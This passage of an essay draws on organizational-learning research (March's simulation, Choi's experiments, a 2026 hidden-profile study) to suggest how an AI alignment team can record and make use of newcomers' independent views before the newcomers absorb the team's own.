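Newcomers also bring different views, but they may adopt the team's views before the team can learn from them. Suppose a newcomer in March's simulation of organizational learning disagrees with the official view on ten points. If she adopts each official belief with a probability of 0.9 per round, she will keep an average of one difference after the first round. At a probability of 0.1, she will still have about five after six rounds. The simulated organization ends up with the most accurate knowledge when its members adopt its views slowly and it learns from them quickly.

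An alignment team could record what newcomers think in their first days. Before reading the team's plans, newcomers could rate the main threat models and predict the results of the next few experiments. They could do this again after three months and say what evidence led to each change. If they can't name any, they may have just absorbed the team's views. Newcomers still need to learn the team's vocabulary and roles quickly, but they can do that without being told which threat model to believe.

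Some experiments suggest that newcomers make the rest of a team more inventive too. In two experiments (Choi, 2005), groups whose membership changed between tasks produced more ideas, and more kinds of ideas, than groups that stayed the same. Newcomers who had produced many ideas before also made the existing members more creative. These experiments measured the number and variety of ideas, so they are weaker evidence about research, where most ideas fail.

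*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, an extension of March's simulation, suggests keeping turnover low. Low turnover there reduced the harm from members adopting official views too quickly. The team's knowledge of who knows what would also keep going out of date if people were replaced faster.

Recording a newcomer's views doesn't ensure that anyone will use them. Silicon Canals describes a June 2026 study by Sydney Phlegar and colleagues in which two people chatted for five minutes about what makes a good airline pilot while a third watched a nature video. The three then chose among four applicants for a pilot's job. When one of the original pair held the crucial information, 28.7% of teams chose the right applicant, compared with only 15% when the newcomer held it. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

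Every team in the study had the five-minute chat, so the experiment can't show that the chat caused the difference. But it gives an alignment team a reason to ask newcomers for their evidence before the others speak, and to tell everyone what each newcomer is expert in.

Newcomers may also hold back ideas. According to Toronto Metropolitan University, Montani, Dufour and Andiappan (2025) found that trusting their coworkers made newcomers more innovative. The effect was strongest in teams that argued a lot about the work but had little personal conflict. A team that hides its disagreements to make a good impression may therefore hear fewer new ideas from newcomers.

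Someone who wants to please a new employer may also rate threat models to match the team's published papers. Anonymous ratings would help if several people join at once, but not if only one does. If all the recruits come from the same training programme, their first ratings may show that they already think like the team, and the team would have to recruit elsewhere to find different views.
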